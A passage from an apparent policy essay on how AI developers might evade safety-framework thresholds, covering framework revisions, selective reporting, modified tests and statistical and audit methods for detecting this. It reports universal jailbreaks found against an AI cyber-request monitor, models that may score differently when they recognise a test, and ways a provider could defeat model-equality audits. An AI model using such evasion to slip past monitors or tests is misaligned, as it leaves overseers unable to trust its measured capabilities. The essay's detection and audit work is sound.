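However, the safeguards are expensive, so a company has a reason to classify models cautiously only when it must. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the models it monitors. Safeguards can also flag innocent users. On a deliberately difficult set of examples for GPT-5.3-Codex, only 24% of the replies the monitor flagged belonged to the categories it was meant to detect.

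OpenAI applied precaution to only one half of its rule for GPT-5.3-Codex. It treated the model as High in cyber capability because it was uncertain, but did not require misalignment safeguards even though it was also uncertain about the model's autonomy. The test results could justify this difference, since the model had passed the cyber tests while proxy tests suggested it lacked autonomy. But that justification depends on the proxies being good, and OpenAI had itself described its autonomy evaluations as not yet robust.

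### Old and new text in two frameworks

A company can also change the threshold openly. OpenAI replaced its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) with a second version in April 2025, and Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. The table compares four changes.

| Subject | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion (OpenAI) | A tracked category with High and Critical levels | Outside the framework; other company policies apply |
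| Working alone for long periods (OpenAI) | Part of "Model Autonomy", a tracked category | A research category with no set threshold |
| Deciding whether safeguards are adequate (OpenAI) | Repeat the capability tests with safeguards on; release only at "medium" or below | Assess each safeguard and judge whether the remaining risk is low enough |
| Required safeguards are not ready (Anthropic) | Pause | No general commitment to pause |

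OpenAI removed persuasion because it thought the problem needed society-wide solutions and did not meet its criteria for severe harm. It said it would still prohibit political campaigning with its products and investigate influence operations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the old Critical level described a model that could persuade people to act against their natural interest, and that a society-wide response could not deal with such a model. He also argued that a preparedness framework should track a danger long before it becomes serious.

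OpenAI gave a different reason for moving long-range autonomy. It said its account of how the ability could cause harm was not yet mature enough. It split the old autonomy category and kept AI self-improvement as a tracked category. Ten months later, OpenAI made a safeguard for GPT-5.3-Codex depend on long-range autonomy, even though it no longer had a threshold for that ability.

The old method of checking safeguards was flawed, as OpenAI acknowledged when dropping it. A safeguarded model may refuse every question in a standard capability test and still answer an attacker who rephrases the questions. Testing each safeguard directly is better, but OpenAI also replaced a fixed condition for release with a judgement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

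The second version also allows OpenAI to reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that reducing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the reduction and remain more protective than the competitor.

Anthropic's revision, version 3.0 of its RSP, went further by dropping the core commitment to pause. The earlier RSP promised that if a model reached a certain capability, Anthropic would apply the matching safeguard or pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company can still choose to hold back, as it says it did when it delayed one model's pre-training.

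Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", a reason that applies to any threshold. He did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements because of this pressure.

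Suppose a model scores 52 on a test with a threshold of 50. Staff have little reason to dispute the result if crossing the threshold means adding a cheap filter, but they have a strong reason to look for faults in the test if it means stopping development for six months. Weakening the required response removes some of that pressure, but it also removes protection when the test is right. A company could instead address the pressure by letting someone else decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

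Gallagher argues that the RSP failed because it applied to Anthropic alone, not because its requirements were wrong. A second criticism concerns the separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published to comply with SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the RSP, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. When Anthropic published it, the company said the RSP would remain its voluntary statement of best practice, even where that went beyond the law. The state can therefore enforce the framework but not the RSP.

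### Telling a correction from a relaxation

One way to classify a revision is to apply the old and new texts to the same models. If a model loses a safeguard under the new text but its risk has not changed, the revision is a relaxation, whatever the company's motive. It is a correction if the company can show that the old text measured the danger badly and the new one measures it better.

By this test, OpenAI's new way of checking safeguards is largely a correction. Dropping persuasion is a relaxation unless the company's other policies protect the public equally well. Anthropic's removal of the pause is also a relaxation, and the company's main reasons concern competition and incentives rather than an error in measuring risk. A relaxation can still be defensible, since the public might be no safer if a pause by one company only let a less careful competitor take the lead. That argument depends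 on what competitors would do, which outsiders can debate because Anthropic announced the change.

Timing is also informative, because a company has less to gain from changing its text a year before any model approaches the threshold than in the week of a release. OpenAI published its clarification about autonomy in the document covering the model that needed it. This does not prove that OpenAI chose its reading to suit the model, since people often discover an ambiguity only when they first apply a rule. OpenAI could have avoided the suspicion by applying a strict reading of the old wording to every model already in testing.

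SB 53 lets a developer change its framework, even to relax it, but requires it to publish any material change and the justification within 30 days. Dean Ball, a policy writer whom Gallagher cites, considers this flexibility a strength because AI changes too quickly for legislators to write the best standards into law. Gallagher would prefer a system like the one for American financial accounting, in which an expert body writes the standards under a federal regulator's supervision.

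According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced its current rewrite of the framework as its models approached or reached levels it had first imagined mostly in 2023. OpenAI said it wanted to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. In November, it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out protections for research, internal use and release. Readers can compare the old and new texts in the same way, starting with whether each requires misalignment safeguards inside the company for a High cyber model.

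### Antidepressant trials that journals did not publish

Even a fixed, clear threshold gives little protection if readers see only the favourable results. Selective reporting is well documented in medicine because drug companies must register the trials they intend to use to seek approval with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so the agency holds results that may never reach a journal.

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's files with the published literature on 12 antidepressants. The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients.

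| FDA's view of the trial | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 11 | 3 | 22 | 36 |
| All trials | 48 | 3 | 23 | 74 |

A doctor who read only the journals would have found 51 trials, 94% of them apparently positive. In the FDA's files, 51% of the trials were positive. Selective publication accounted for part of the difference. The rest came from 11 trials that the FDA considered negative or questionable but the published articles presented as successes. Across all the drugs, the benefit looked 32% larger in the published data than in the FDA's.

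Turner and colleagues could not determine whether companies had failed to submit the missing studies or journals had rejected them. Their evidence shows a strong bias in what doctors could read, but it doesn't show that each missing trial went unpublished because someone meant to deceive.

An AI developer usually controls both the tests and the report, so it can create the same bias on its own. Suppose it runs ten tests of biological knowledge, and the model exceeds the warning level on four. If the developer publishes only the other six, every published figure can be accurate and the model will still look safe. It could also publish all ten but describe the four high scores as irrelevant to real attacks, which would resemble the way journals presented the 11 trials as successes. That description might be right, so readers need the developer's reasons as well as the scores.

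### Missing safety results for Chinese models

No public authority has a complete record of AI safety tests to compare with what developers publish. Researchers can count publications, but they cannot tell from the count what companies left out.

The Indian Express reported on such a count by SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm. SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent, had released since 2021. It looked for specific results for a named model, such as those from tests of harmful output, jailbreak resistance or dangerous capabilities. It did not count general statements that a company had tested a model or trained it to be safe.

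Only 31 releases, or 3.6%, had a published result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model. For nine of them, or 1.1% of all releases, the result was available by launch. The other 22 results appeared after launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases.

The companies could have tested their models privately, so the lack of published results doesn't prove that they ran no tests. It also doesn't show that they hid bad results, because SemiAnalysis saw only what was published, whereas Turner and colleagues could compare published trials with unpublished ones. According to SemiAnalysis, China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users. They don't require developers to publish risk assessments based on a model's capabilities, so a company could publish none without breaking the rules.

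A share of all releases is also a crude measure, since a small variant of a tested model needs less new evidence than a powerful new model. SemiAnalysis' more worrying finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering all of cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers. The firm gave no comparable figures for American companies, so its count doesn't show how much the two countries differ. Leading American developers have published system cards or similar reports for some major models.

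### Whether a system card supports its conclusion

A developer may publish a system card whose results do not justify releasing the model. To judge the release, a reader needs to know which version the developer tested, what result would have triggered the duty, and why the actual result did not.

On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3, which raised the question of whether an updated mode needs its own evaluations. The mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised in its framework to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run further safety evaluations and that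 these supported the launch.

Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week later, and Google published a separate model card for it. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, which the timing makes plausible but does not prove. Whichever model it used, the older results alone could not show that a system with such a large gain was safe, and outsiders could not judge further tests from a statement that the system had passed them.

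OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex contains much more evidence, including results that count against the company. Experts spent 3,526 hours attacking the system that monitors conversations for dangerous cyber requests. They found six complete universal jailbreaks, which worked on all the test examples, and 132 cases in which the monitor failed to block something it should have. The UK AI Security Institute developed another universal jailbreak in about ten hours of manual work. This jailbreak succeeded on 78% of a set of prohibited cyber requests when the testers allowed up to 200 attempts at each.

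OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. It argued that such jailbreaks were hard to find, that account checks could still catch users who succeeded, and that it could fix weaknesses quickly. The attacks are evidence that the monitor alone was not enough. They provide much less evidence about whether the account checks would catch a skilled attacker in time, so OpenAI's conclusion depends on separate evidence about those checks.

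A company's published scores can also differ from those it uses to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. On one biology test, the card shows a dip for the earlier GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI attributes to the model declining to answer fully in 30% of cases. For its threshold decisions, OpenAI counts such refusals as successes so that they do not hide an ability. If a model answers 50% of questions correctly and refuses another 30%, a chart of correct answers shows 50%, but OpenAI would use 80% for its decision. If the threshold were 60%, a reader who saw only the chart would wrongly conclude that the duty did not apply.

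## Detecting partitioning by repeated tests and statistics

Outsiders usually have only the released model and whatever its developer has published about it. They can still retest the model with one condition changed and see whether the score changes more than it should. If they have figures for many models, they can also check whether suspiciously many fall just below a threshold. Neither method can establish a developer's motives.

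### How to modify a test

A circumventing product passes the official test however often an authority repeats it. Oeko-Institut describes how ANTICSS, the EU project on appliances, got around this with modified tests. A modified test is a standard test with one suspect condition slightly changed, and the procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the condition that the product may be exploiting.
2. Change that condition slightly.
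3. Keep everything else as the standard prescribes.
4. Compare the two results, and investigate if they differ by more than the permitted measurement tolerance.

The tolerance in the last step comes from EU law, which allows for small measurement differences when an authority checks a manufacturer's figures. ANTICSS used the same margins to decide when a change was large enough to matter.

Testers choose what to change based on the behaviour they suspect. If a machine might recognise the laboratory's exact voltage or room temperature, they change that condition slightly. If a television might save power only until its owner first opens the settings menu, they change the settings, restore the factory ones and measure again. If a machine might run efficiently only for a set number of cycles, they can run it for a few more cycles than the standard requires, though ANTICSS did not try this.

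The change to the test has to be small because a large one could affect any product's results. Graulich and colleagues distinguish modified tests from tests meant to be more realistic, such as a new ten-minute video that the organisation CLASP made for measuring televisions. If a television uses more power with the new video, the old video may simply have been unrepresentative. The road measurements of Volkswagen's cars had a similar weakness because they changed many conditions at once, so the company could blame driving patterns.

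### A dishwasher and a washing machine

The dishwasher's maker told laboratories, but not customers, to remove a rack and split the cutlery basket. ANTICSS tested the dishwasher once according to those instructions and once as delivered.

| Measurement | With the laboratory instructions | As delivered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place settings that fit | 16 | 12 | −25% |
| Energy per place setting | 47.2 Wh | 60.9 Wh | +29% |
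| Water per place setting | 0.68 litres | 0.91 litres | +34% |

In the second test, the machine used about the same water and slightly less energy per cycle but washed fewer dishes, so a household would have to run it more often than the label implied. ANTICSS classed this as circumvention because the changes exceeded the tolerances and only laboratories had the instructions. The machine's energy class was the same in both tests, so checking the class alone would not have revealed the problem.

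For the washing machine, the suspect condition was the weight of the laundry. The standard calls for tests at full and half load, which were 10 and 5 kilograms for this model. ANTICSS ran the same 60°C programme at other weights.

| Load | Energy used |
|---|---|
| 3 kg | 0.67 kWh |
| 4 kg | 0.63 kWh |
| **5 kg (official half load)** | **0.55 kWh** |
| 6 kg | 0.95 kWh |
| 6.5 kg | 0.92 kWh |
| 8 kg | 0.88 kWh |
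| **10 kg (official full load)** | **0.81 kWh** |

A machine normally uses more energy for more laundry. But this machine used less at 10 kilograms than at 6, and adding one kilogram to the official half load raised its consumption by 73%.

Oeko-Institut considered two explanations. The machine might run efficiently whenever the load is roughly 5 or 10 kilograms, which would also benefit some households. Or it might use a sensor to detect the exact test weights and save energy only then, which would be circumvention. ANTICSS could not tell which was right and classed the model as borderline. Testing 4.8 and 5.2 kilograms might have helped, because a household could easily wash loads of those weights by chance, but the nearest loads in the published results are 4 and 6 kilograms.

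### Six models out of 24

According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, 38 organisations replied to the project's survey and reported 39 suspicious cases. Of these, 21 were duplicates, ordinary breaches of the rules or products that complied. The remaining 18 covered eight types of product. ANTICSS tested three models of each type, 24 in all, and six showed some kind of circumvention behaviour. Only the dishwasher met the full definition. The other five (the washing machine, a refrigerator and three ovens) were borderline.

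Six in 24 is 25%, but the share of appliances on the market that circumvent tests is probably lower, because ANTICSS did not choose its models at random. If a tip named a model, ANTICSS chose that one. Otherwise it looked for models with the suspicious feature and favoured those in the best energy classes, whose makers it thought were under the most pressure. To estimate how much energy circumvention wastes across the EU, the project therefore had to rely on experts' guesses about market shares. Where nobody could offer a share for the lowest estimate, it assumed 5%. Graulich and colleagues give a realistic range of about 100 to 400 gigawatt-hours a year, rising to 1,435 gigawatt-hours if every product technically capable of the behaviour showed it.

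Another weakness of the results is that ANTICSS did not establish that a modified test gives the same result when a laboratory repeats it or a different laboratory runs it. The project's experts expected such small, well-documented changes to make little difference to a product that doesn't circumvent the test. They regarded the standard and modified results as broadly comparable, but did not consider the modified results usable for enforcing the law. The uncertainty about repeat results matters little for a dishwasher with room for four fewer place settings, but a result just outside the tolerance could be noise.

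### A formal definition of clean software

*Is your software on dope?* (D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues, 2017) turns the idea behind modified tests into a mathematical definition of when a program is free of software doping. Software doping means hidden functions that serve the manufacturer or another party against the interest of the user or society.

Their simplest definition requires a program to behave properly on the standard inputs, meaning those used in the official test. Volkswagen's software would have satisfied it, since the cars behaved properly in the test. They therefore added a stronger condition, which also covers inputs close to the standard ones. For a program that always gives the same output for the same input, it needs these symbols:

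- F is the program, and F(x) is its output for the input x.
- x is a standard input, and x′ is any other input.
- dᵢ(x, x′) is the distance between the two inputs.
- dₒ(F(x), F(x′)) is the distance between the two outputs.
- κᵢ (kappa) is the largest change of input that the rule covers.
- κₒ is the largest change of output that the rule permits.

The program is "robustly clean" if, for every standard input x and every input x′:

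whenever dᵢ(x, x′) ≤ κᵢ, then dₒ(F(x), F(x′)) ≤ κₒ

A small departure from the test must cause only a limited change in the result. In *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight*, Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) picture these two limits as tubes, one around the standard input and one around its output. Any input inside the first tube must give an output inside the second.

D'Argenio and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary emission controller. It reads the throttle position x, which is above 0 and at most 2, and injects a dose of cleaning fluid into the exhaust. The emissions are x³ / (2 × dose). The official test covers throttle positions only up to 1.

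The clean controller always injects a dose of x², so its emissions are x³ / 2x², or x/2. The doped controller does the same up to x = 1. Above that, it saves fluid by injecting only x, and its emissions become x³ / 2x, or x²/2.

| Throttle | In the official test? | Clean controller's emissions | Doped controller's emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Yes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | No | 0.75 | 1.125 |
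| 2 | No | 1 | 2 |

Let κᵢ be 2, so that the rule covers every throttle position, and let κₒ be 1. The clean controller's emissions lie between 0 and 1, so no two differ by more than 1. The doped controller emits 0.5 at throttle 1 but 2 at throttle 2, and this difference of 1.5 breaks the rule.

A fixed limit can miss doping when the input changes only slightly. Between throttle 1 and throttle 1.5, the doped controller's emissions rise by 0.625, which is within the limit of 1. D'Argenio and colleagues therefore offer a second version in which the permitted change in output depends on the change in input. If the output may change by no more than the input does, a throttle change of 0.5 allows emissions to change by at most 0.5. The doped controller now fails, while the clean one, whose emissions change by 0.25, passes.

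Many programs, including AI models, can give different outputs for the same input. For such programs, every output possible under the standard input must have a close match among the outputs for x′, and vice versa. The full definition also compares copies of the program with different fixed parameters, such as printers fitted with compatible ink cartridges from different makers.

### The definition applied to a real car

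*Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) tests the definition on a real diesel car, setting κᵢ at 15 kilometres per hour and κₒ at 180 milligrams of nitrogen oxides (NOx) per kilometre. With the car on rollers, a driver followed the official European speed pattern of the time, then a version with harder acceleration, then one in which the speed varied by up to 5 kilometres per hour from the official pattern.

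The car emitted 180 milligrams of NOx per kilometre in the official pattern and 204 with harder acceleration, a difference well within the permitted change. With the wavering speed it emitted 584, and the increase of 404 over the official pattern was more than twice the permitted change. Both modified drives stayed within 15 kilometres per hour of the official one. The car also emitted slightly less carbon dioxide in them, so it probably was not burning more fuel.

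This clearly violates the limits, but the researchers chose those limits themselves and the manufacturer never agreed to them. Even the 180 milligrams in the official pattern did not match the car's data sheet, probably because the researchers' set-up was not calibrated and did not include the manufacturer's own preparations. The result shows that the car's emissions were very sensitive to a small change in driving, but not that anyone designed them to be.

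The definition deliberately leaves out intent. D'Argenio and colleagues mention an iPhone update that disabled phones after unauthorised repairs. This looked intentional at first but turned out to be a software fault, which Apple fixed. A test of behaviour would give the same result whether or not the disabling was intended.

Passing is also weaker evidence than failing. One violation proves that a program is not clean under the chosen limits, but a program that passes every test may still break those limits on an untested input. When a program can give different outputs for the same input, testers can also never confirm that they have seen every possible output, because each run shows only one.

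### Applying modified tests to AI models

The same approach works for an AI model if the tester can choose a suspect condition and change little else. Three kinds of change are useful:

- **Wording.** The tester rewrites the public tasks, or writes private ones of the same kind and difficulty, so that a model which recognises the originals loses that cue.
- **Tools.** The tester switches on a tool that customers have but the developer left out, such as a web search or a way to run code.
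- **Account.** The tester repeats the test through an ordinary customer's account, in case the developer treats known evaluators differently. This corresponds to the printer cartridges in the formal definition.

Before modifying the developer's test, the tester should repeat it with the published settings. If the score differs from the developer's, the developer may have tested another version of the model or described the settings incompletely. The repeated score then becomes the baseline for the modified test, so that both scores come from the same people using the same software.

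The main difficulty is measuring the distance between inputs. The difference between two speeds can be measured in kilometres per hour, but tasks written in words have no such scale. Adding the one word "not" to a question reverses its meaning, while rewriting the question completely may not change its meaning at all. Experts would have to judge whether two tasks are equivalent, ideally without knowing how the model scored on them. The permitted change in the score is easier to state, but someone has to set it before the test, because testers who choose it afterwards can make almost any model pass or fail.

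Suppose the threshold is 50 and a developer reports a score of 44. An outside group runs 400 standard tasks and also gets 44, then runs 400 reworded ones and gets 57. With 400 tasks, each score has a typical error of about 2.5 points, and the difference between two scores has a typical error of about 3.5, so chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than 7 points. The 13-point rise is well outside that margin and puts the model over the threshold.

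The direction of the change matters. Public test questions often end up in training data, so a model may score higher on the originals because it has seen the answers. In that case, a lower score on private tasks means the public test overstated the model's ability. For a safety threshold, the worrying result is a score that rises when the signs of a test disappear.

Separate measurements can also hide a problem, as one of the borderline ovens shows. The standard measures energy use and temperature in two steps. In its economy mode, this oven held the set temperature of 190°C for only about 20 minutes of the 54-minute energy test, then cooled to 89°C. It heated up again and kept a steady temperature for the temperature test. An AI developer could similarly show that a model refuses dangerous requests with one setting and is useful to biologists with another. To check for this, a tester would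 mix both kinds of request in the same run with the same settings.

### Why an innocent model may fail

An AI model's test scores can change a lot for reasons unrelated to evasion. For example, GPT-6 Astra's two published scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed by 37 points because of the harness alone, so a rule that treated any change of more than 7 points as suspicious would have flagged them.

Rewording can have a similar effect even if the model does not detect that it is being tested. A new version of a question may be clearer or may accidentally give away part of the answer. A model may also misread an unusual answer format or run out of time on a longer question.

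The best safeguard is to run the same modified test on other models. ANTICSS could do this because it had three models of each product. When it tested a second oven, the temperature stayed steady in both steps, so the first oven's drop was not something all ovens do under that standard. The table extends the invented example to three comparison models from other developers.

| Model | Standard tasks | Reworded tasks | Change |
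|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 44 | 57 | +13 |
| Comparison 1 | 38 | 41 | +3 |
| Comparison 2 | 52 | 56 | +4 |
| Comparison 3 | 61 | 63 | +2 |

The reworded tasks seem to be slightly easier, since the comparison models gained 3 points on average. That leaves 10 points of the suspect model's gain unexplained. If all four models had gained about 13 points, the new tasks would almost certainly explain the increase.

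Comparison models are less helpful if they have the same problem, as when several developers trained on the same public questions. They can also differ from the suspect model in innocent ways. For example, a model that reasons at length may benefit more from a clearer question than a model that answers immediately.

Biewer and colleagues describe a method that searches automatically for inputs likely to break the limits, which is more efficient than trying inputs at random. But testers who try many changes should repeat the most suspicious one with new tasks before reporting it. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm and they make 20 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

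The developer must retest even if the explanation is innocent, because customers who can ask the reworded questions can use the ability measured by the higher score.

### Retesting the released model with more effort

Outsiders can also look for weak elicitation by putting more work into the test than the developer did, for example with better prompts or more attempts. The UK AI Security Institute showed that persistence can work when it jailbroke GPT-5.3-Codex, allowing up to 200 attempts at each request.

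If outsiders retest the model using only what any customer has, and get 57 where the developer reported 44, then the developer's test understated what customers can do. If they also get 44, they may have made the same mistakes as the developer, or lacked the skill or money to do better. A failed attempt to raise the score therefore does not confirm that the model is below the threshold.

It helps to test the released model rather than a copy that the developer supplies. ANTICSS bought its appliances, which made it harder for a manufacturer to send an unusually good one. Testers can get similar protection with an AI model by using a customer account. The developer can still update the model on its servers between tests, so testers need to record the version and date of every run and repeat the baseline at the end. A hidden fallback to a weaker model, like the one in Fable 5, can also distort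 the score.

Private tasks also become less reliable with use. When a tester sends a task to a model on the developer's servers, the developer receives a copy and could train on it. Testers can reduce this problem by using each private task only once or twice and keeping others in reserve.

Outsiders with customer access can't retest a model that a company keeps internal. They also can't directly measure a model without its safeguards, which Bowen and colleagues couldn't do either.

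### Bunching below a threshold

Statistics can sometimes reveal behaviour that no single test would. If a duty starts at a certain size, and people deliberately stay below it, there will be unusually many cases just under that size and unusually few just above. Economists call this bunching, and they measure it by comparing the actual number of cases at each size with an estimate of how many there would be without the duty.

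French employment law provides a well-studied example. A firm that reaches 50 workers must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, create a profit-sharing plan and report its labour contracts every month, among other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied the effect of this threshold in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, using tax records that cover about 200,000 manufacturing firms.

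Their expected distribution is a power law, in which the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases. In their main estimate, the number of firms is proportional to size raised to the power of about −1.8, so there should be only 3.6% fewer firms with 50 workers than with 49, because (50/49)^−1.8 is about 0.964.

Suppose a region has 1,000 firms with exactly 40 workers. The same power law predicts about 694 firms with 49 workers and 669 with 50. If the records show 900 and 400, there are 206 more firms than predicted just below the line and 269 fewer just above it.

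Garicano and colleagues found this shape in the real French figures, with a bulge that starts at around 46 workers, a sharp drop at 50 and a shortage that lasts until about 59. Beyond that, the number of firms follows a power law again, but at a lower level. The United States, where these duties do not apply, has no such bulge. Firms also tended to stay just below the line. About 12% of firms with 49 workers had the same number the following year, compared with 4% of those with 47 and 2% of those with 52. The researchers calculated that the duties cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would.

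### What bunching cannot tell

A bulge is evidence that some firms in a group responded to the line, but it does not identify which ones. In the invented region, 206 of the 900 firms with 49 workers are that size because of the line, and the other 694 would have been that size anyway. An inspector who accused one of the 900 at random would be wrong about three times out of four.

The bulge also does not show how firms stayed below the line. A firm might have hired fewer people, reported fewer than it had, or moved some of them into a second company. Only the first reduces what the law was meant to cover. Garicano and colleagues doubt that misreporting had much effect on their results, because employers who lie to the authorities risk heavy fines and prison. Moreau (2019), in *Inferring Capital-Labor Substitution from Firm-level Distortions*, argues that part of the apparent distortion comes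 from firms under-reporting their size. Both could be right if misreporting exists but is modest.

The same ambiguity would arise with AI, because the count of finished models below the threshold would rise both when a developer trains a smaller model to avoid a duty and when a developer splits up a large training run. Adding up linked workloads can distinguish the two cases.

### Too few frontier models

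Bunching analysis works in France because there are so many firms. By comparison, very few AI models are near any important threshold. In April 2026, only tens of models were likely to pass even the EU's compute threshold soon.

Suppose researchers have reliable figures for 40 models between 10^24 and 10^26 operations, and that without the threshold these would be spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with 20 in each tenfold range. The band from 8 × 10^24 to 10^25 should then contain about two models. Chance alone would put five or more there about 5% of the time, and researchers who also examined the American threshold and a few wider or narrower bands could easily find one such cluster by luck. With 400 models, they would expect about 19 in the band, and 50 would be almost impossible to explain by chance.

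The expected distribution of training runs is also much harder to estimate. The French results were similar in every year from 1995 to 2007, so the researchers knew what a normal year looked like. Because training runs have grown quickly and methods keep changing, last year's models are a poor guide to this year's distribution. Runs may also cluster at certain sizes for practical reasons, such as the number of chips a developer rents or a round budget figure.

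Errors in the figures make the pattern even harder to see. French firms begin to bunch at around 46 workers instead of exactly 49, which Garicano and colleagues attribute to imperfect measurement and to laws that count workers in slightly different ways. In their model, typical errors of roughly 15% still leave a visible bulge, but errors of around 50% make it almost impossible to see. The EU allows estimates of training compute to be off by up to 30%, and outsiders' estimates may be less accurate.

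Statistical detection is even harder with capability scores, because developers set different thresholds on different tests and most publish only a few results. If three companies had scores just below their own thresholds, that would justify a closer look at all three, but statistical methods could establish little more.

### What a register would add

A public authority could make these statistics more useful by keeping a register. For training, developers would enter every run above a certain size when it starts, including runs they later abandon, and record its number of operations and the model it started from. If 20 developers each entered 50 runs, there would be 1,000 observations instead of 40. Because the register would show which runs built on earlier ones, the authority could tell whether three runs were parts of training one model or produced three separate models.

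A register would also reveal repeated results just below a threshold, as the French records do. One model at 95% of a threshold is weak evidence of partitioning. But if a developer's last four models all fell between 90% and 99% of it, while its competitors' models varied widely, the authority would have reason to ask that developer for an explanation. The developer might have a good one, such as a fixed computing budget.

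For evaluations, developers would register each test before running it, with the model version, threshold and scoring rule, and record every score afterwards. Measuring each score by its distance from its own threshold would make different tests roughly comparable. The authority could then find the cause of a bulge just below the threshold. Suppose 80 registered scores lie within 2 points of their thresholds, 41 below and 39 above, which is about what one would expect without interference. If developers published 38 of the lower scores but only 12 of the higher ones, selective reporting would explain the bulge. If instead 60 of the registered scores were below and 20 above, the cause would have to lie earlier, in how developers trained the models or set up the tests.

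Without a register, an outsider sees only the 50 published scores, 38 of them below the threshold, and cannot tell these explanations apart. But a register depends on complete and accurate entries, and it would not expose a developer that tested in secret before registering.

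## Auditing inside the developer: model identity, records and incentives

An outside tester has to take the developer's word for which model it tested. An auditor with access to the company's systems can compare the tested model with the deployed one, read the records of every run and ask staff why they tested as they did. How much this reveals depends on how much access the auditor has and whether it gains or loses by reporting problems.

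### Checking that the deployed model is the tested one

A test result applies to particular weights and settings, but a company can change either and keep the model's name. It might train the model further, add a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text) or quantise it (store the weights less precisely to save memory). Most research on such changes starts from customers' worry that they will pay for a strong model and get a cheaper one. With a safety threshold, the worry is that the developer tested a weaker version than the one it sells, but comparing the two models can detect the switch in either case.

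Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two sets of answers to find out whether they come from the same model. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the method works on many of them:

1. Choose some prompts and collect several answers to each, both from a reference copy of the model and from the service under audit.
2. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they match.
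3. Calculate whether answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources do.
4. Work out how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

The third step uses a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy:

distance = similarity within the reference set + similarity within the service's set − 2 × similarity between the sets

Suppose two reference answers match at 12% of positions on average, and two of the service's answers match at 14%. If a reference answer and a service answer match at 13% on average, the distance is 0.12 + 0.14 − 2 × 0.13 = 0. If they match at only 9%, the distance is 0.08. The auditor can then pool all the answers, split them at random into two new sets and recalculate the distance, repeating this a thousand times. If only four of the random splits give a distance of 0.08 or more, the original difference is unlikely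 to be due to chance.

Gao and colleagues' main simulations used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and an average of ten answers per prompt from each source. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the test detected quantised and watermarked copies with a median success rate of 77.4%. It also detected extra training more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the prompts came from Wikipedia. A released model that its developer calls "nearly identical" to the tested checkpoint could therefore fail this test after very little further training. Failing would show that the model had changed, but not that it had become more dangerous.

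Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Only two of the nine companies behind these services had disclosed changes that could alter the answers. Gao's co-author Percy Liang co-founded one of the nine, Together AI, whose services all passed. Gao and colleagues declare this interest and say that no provider saw the results before publication.

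The audit was possible because Meta publishes its weights. An outsider has no reference copy of a closed model, but an auditor inside the company can use the stored checkpoint.

### Where the comparison fails

A provider can defeat the test by substituting only some of the answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed a model's answers with those of a quantised copy. When the copy supplied 20% of the answers, the test flagged the mixture about as rarely as it would flag an unchanged model. A provider could also recognise an auditor's prompts and send only those to the genuine model. False alarms also occur, because the same weights can give slightly different answers on different software and chips.

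An auditor inside the company can get around the routing trick by taking prompts and answers from the logs of ordinary customer traffic, with personal details removed, then running the same prompts on the stored checkpoint and comparing the answers. This works because the company could not have known in advance which conversations the auditor would pick.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the error rates on services whose true models were known. The equality test wrongly flagged 4.67% of honest cases and missed 18.67% of substitutions. A second method, which matches answers against a library of known models' "fingerprints", wrongly flagged 3% and missed 5%.

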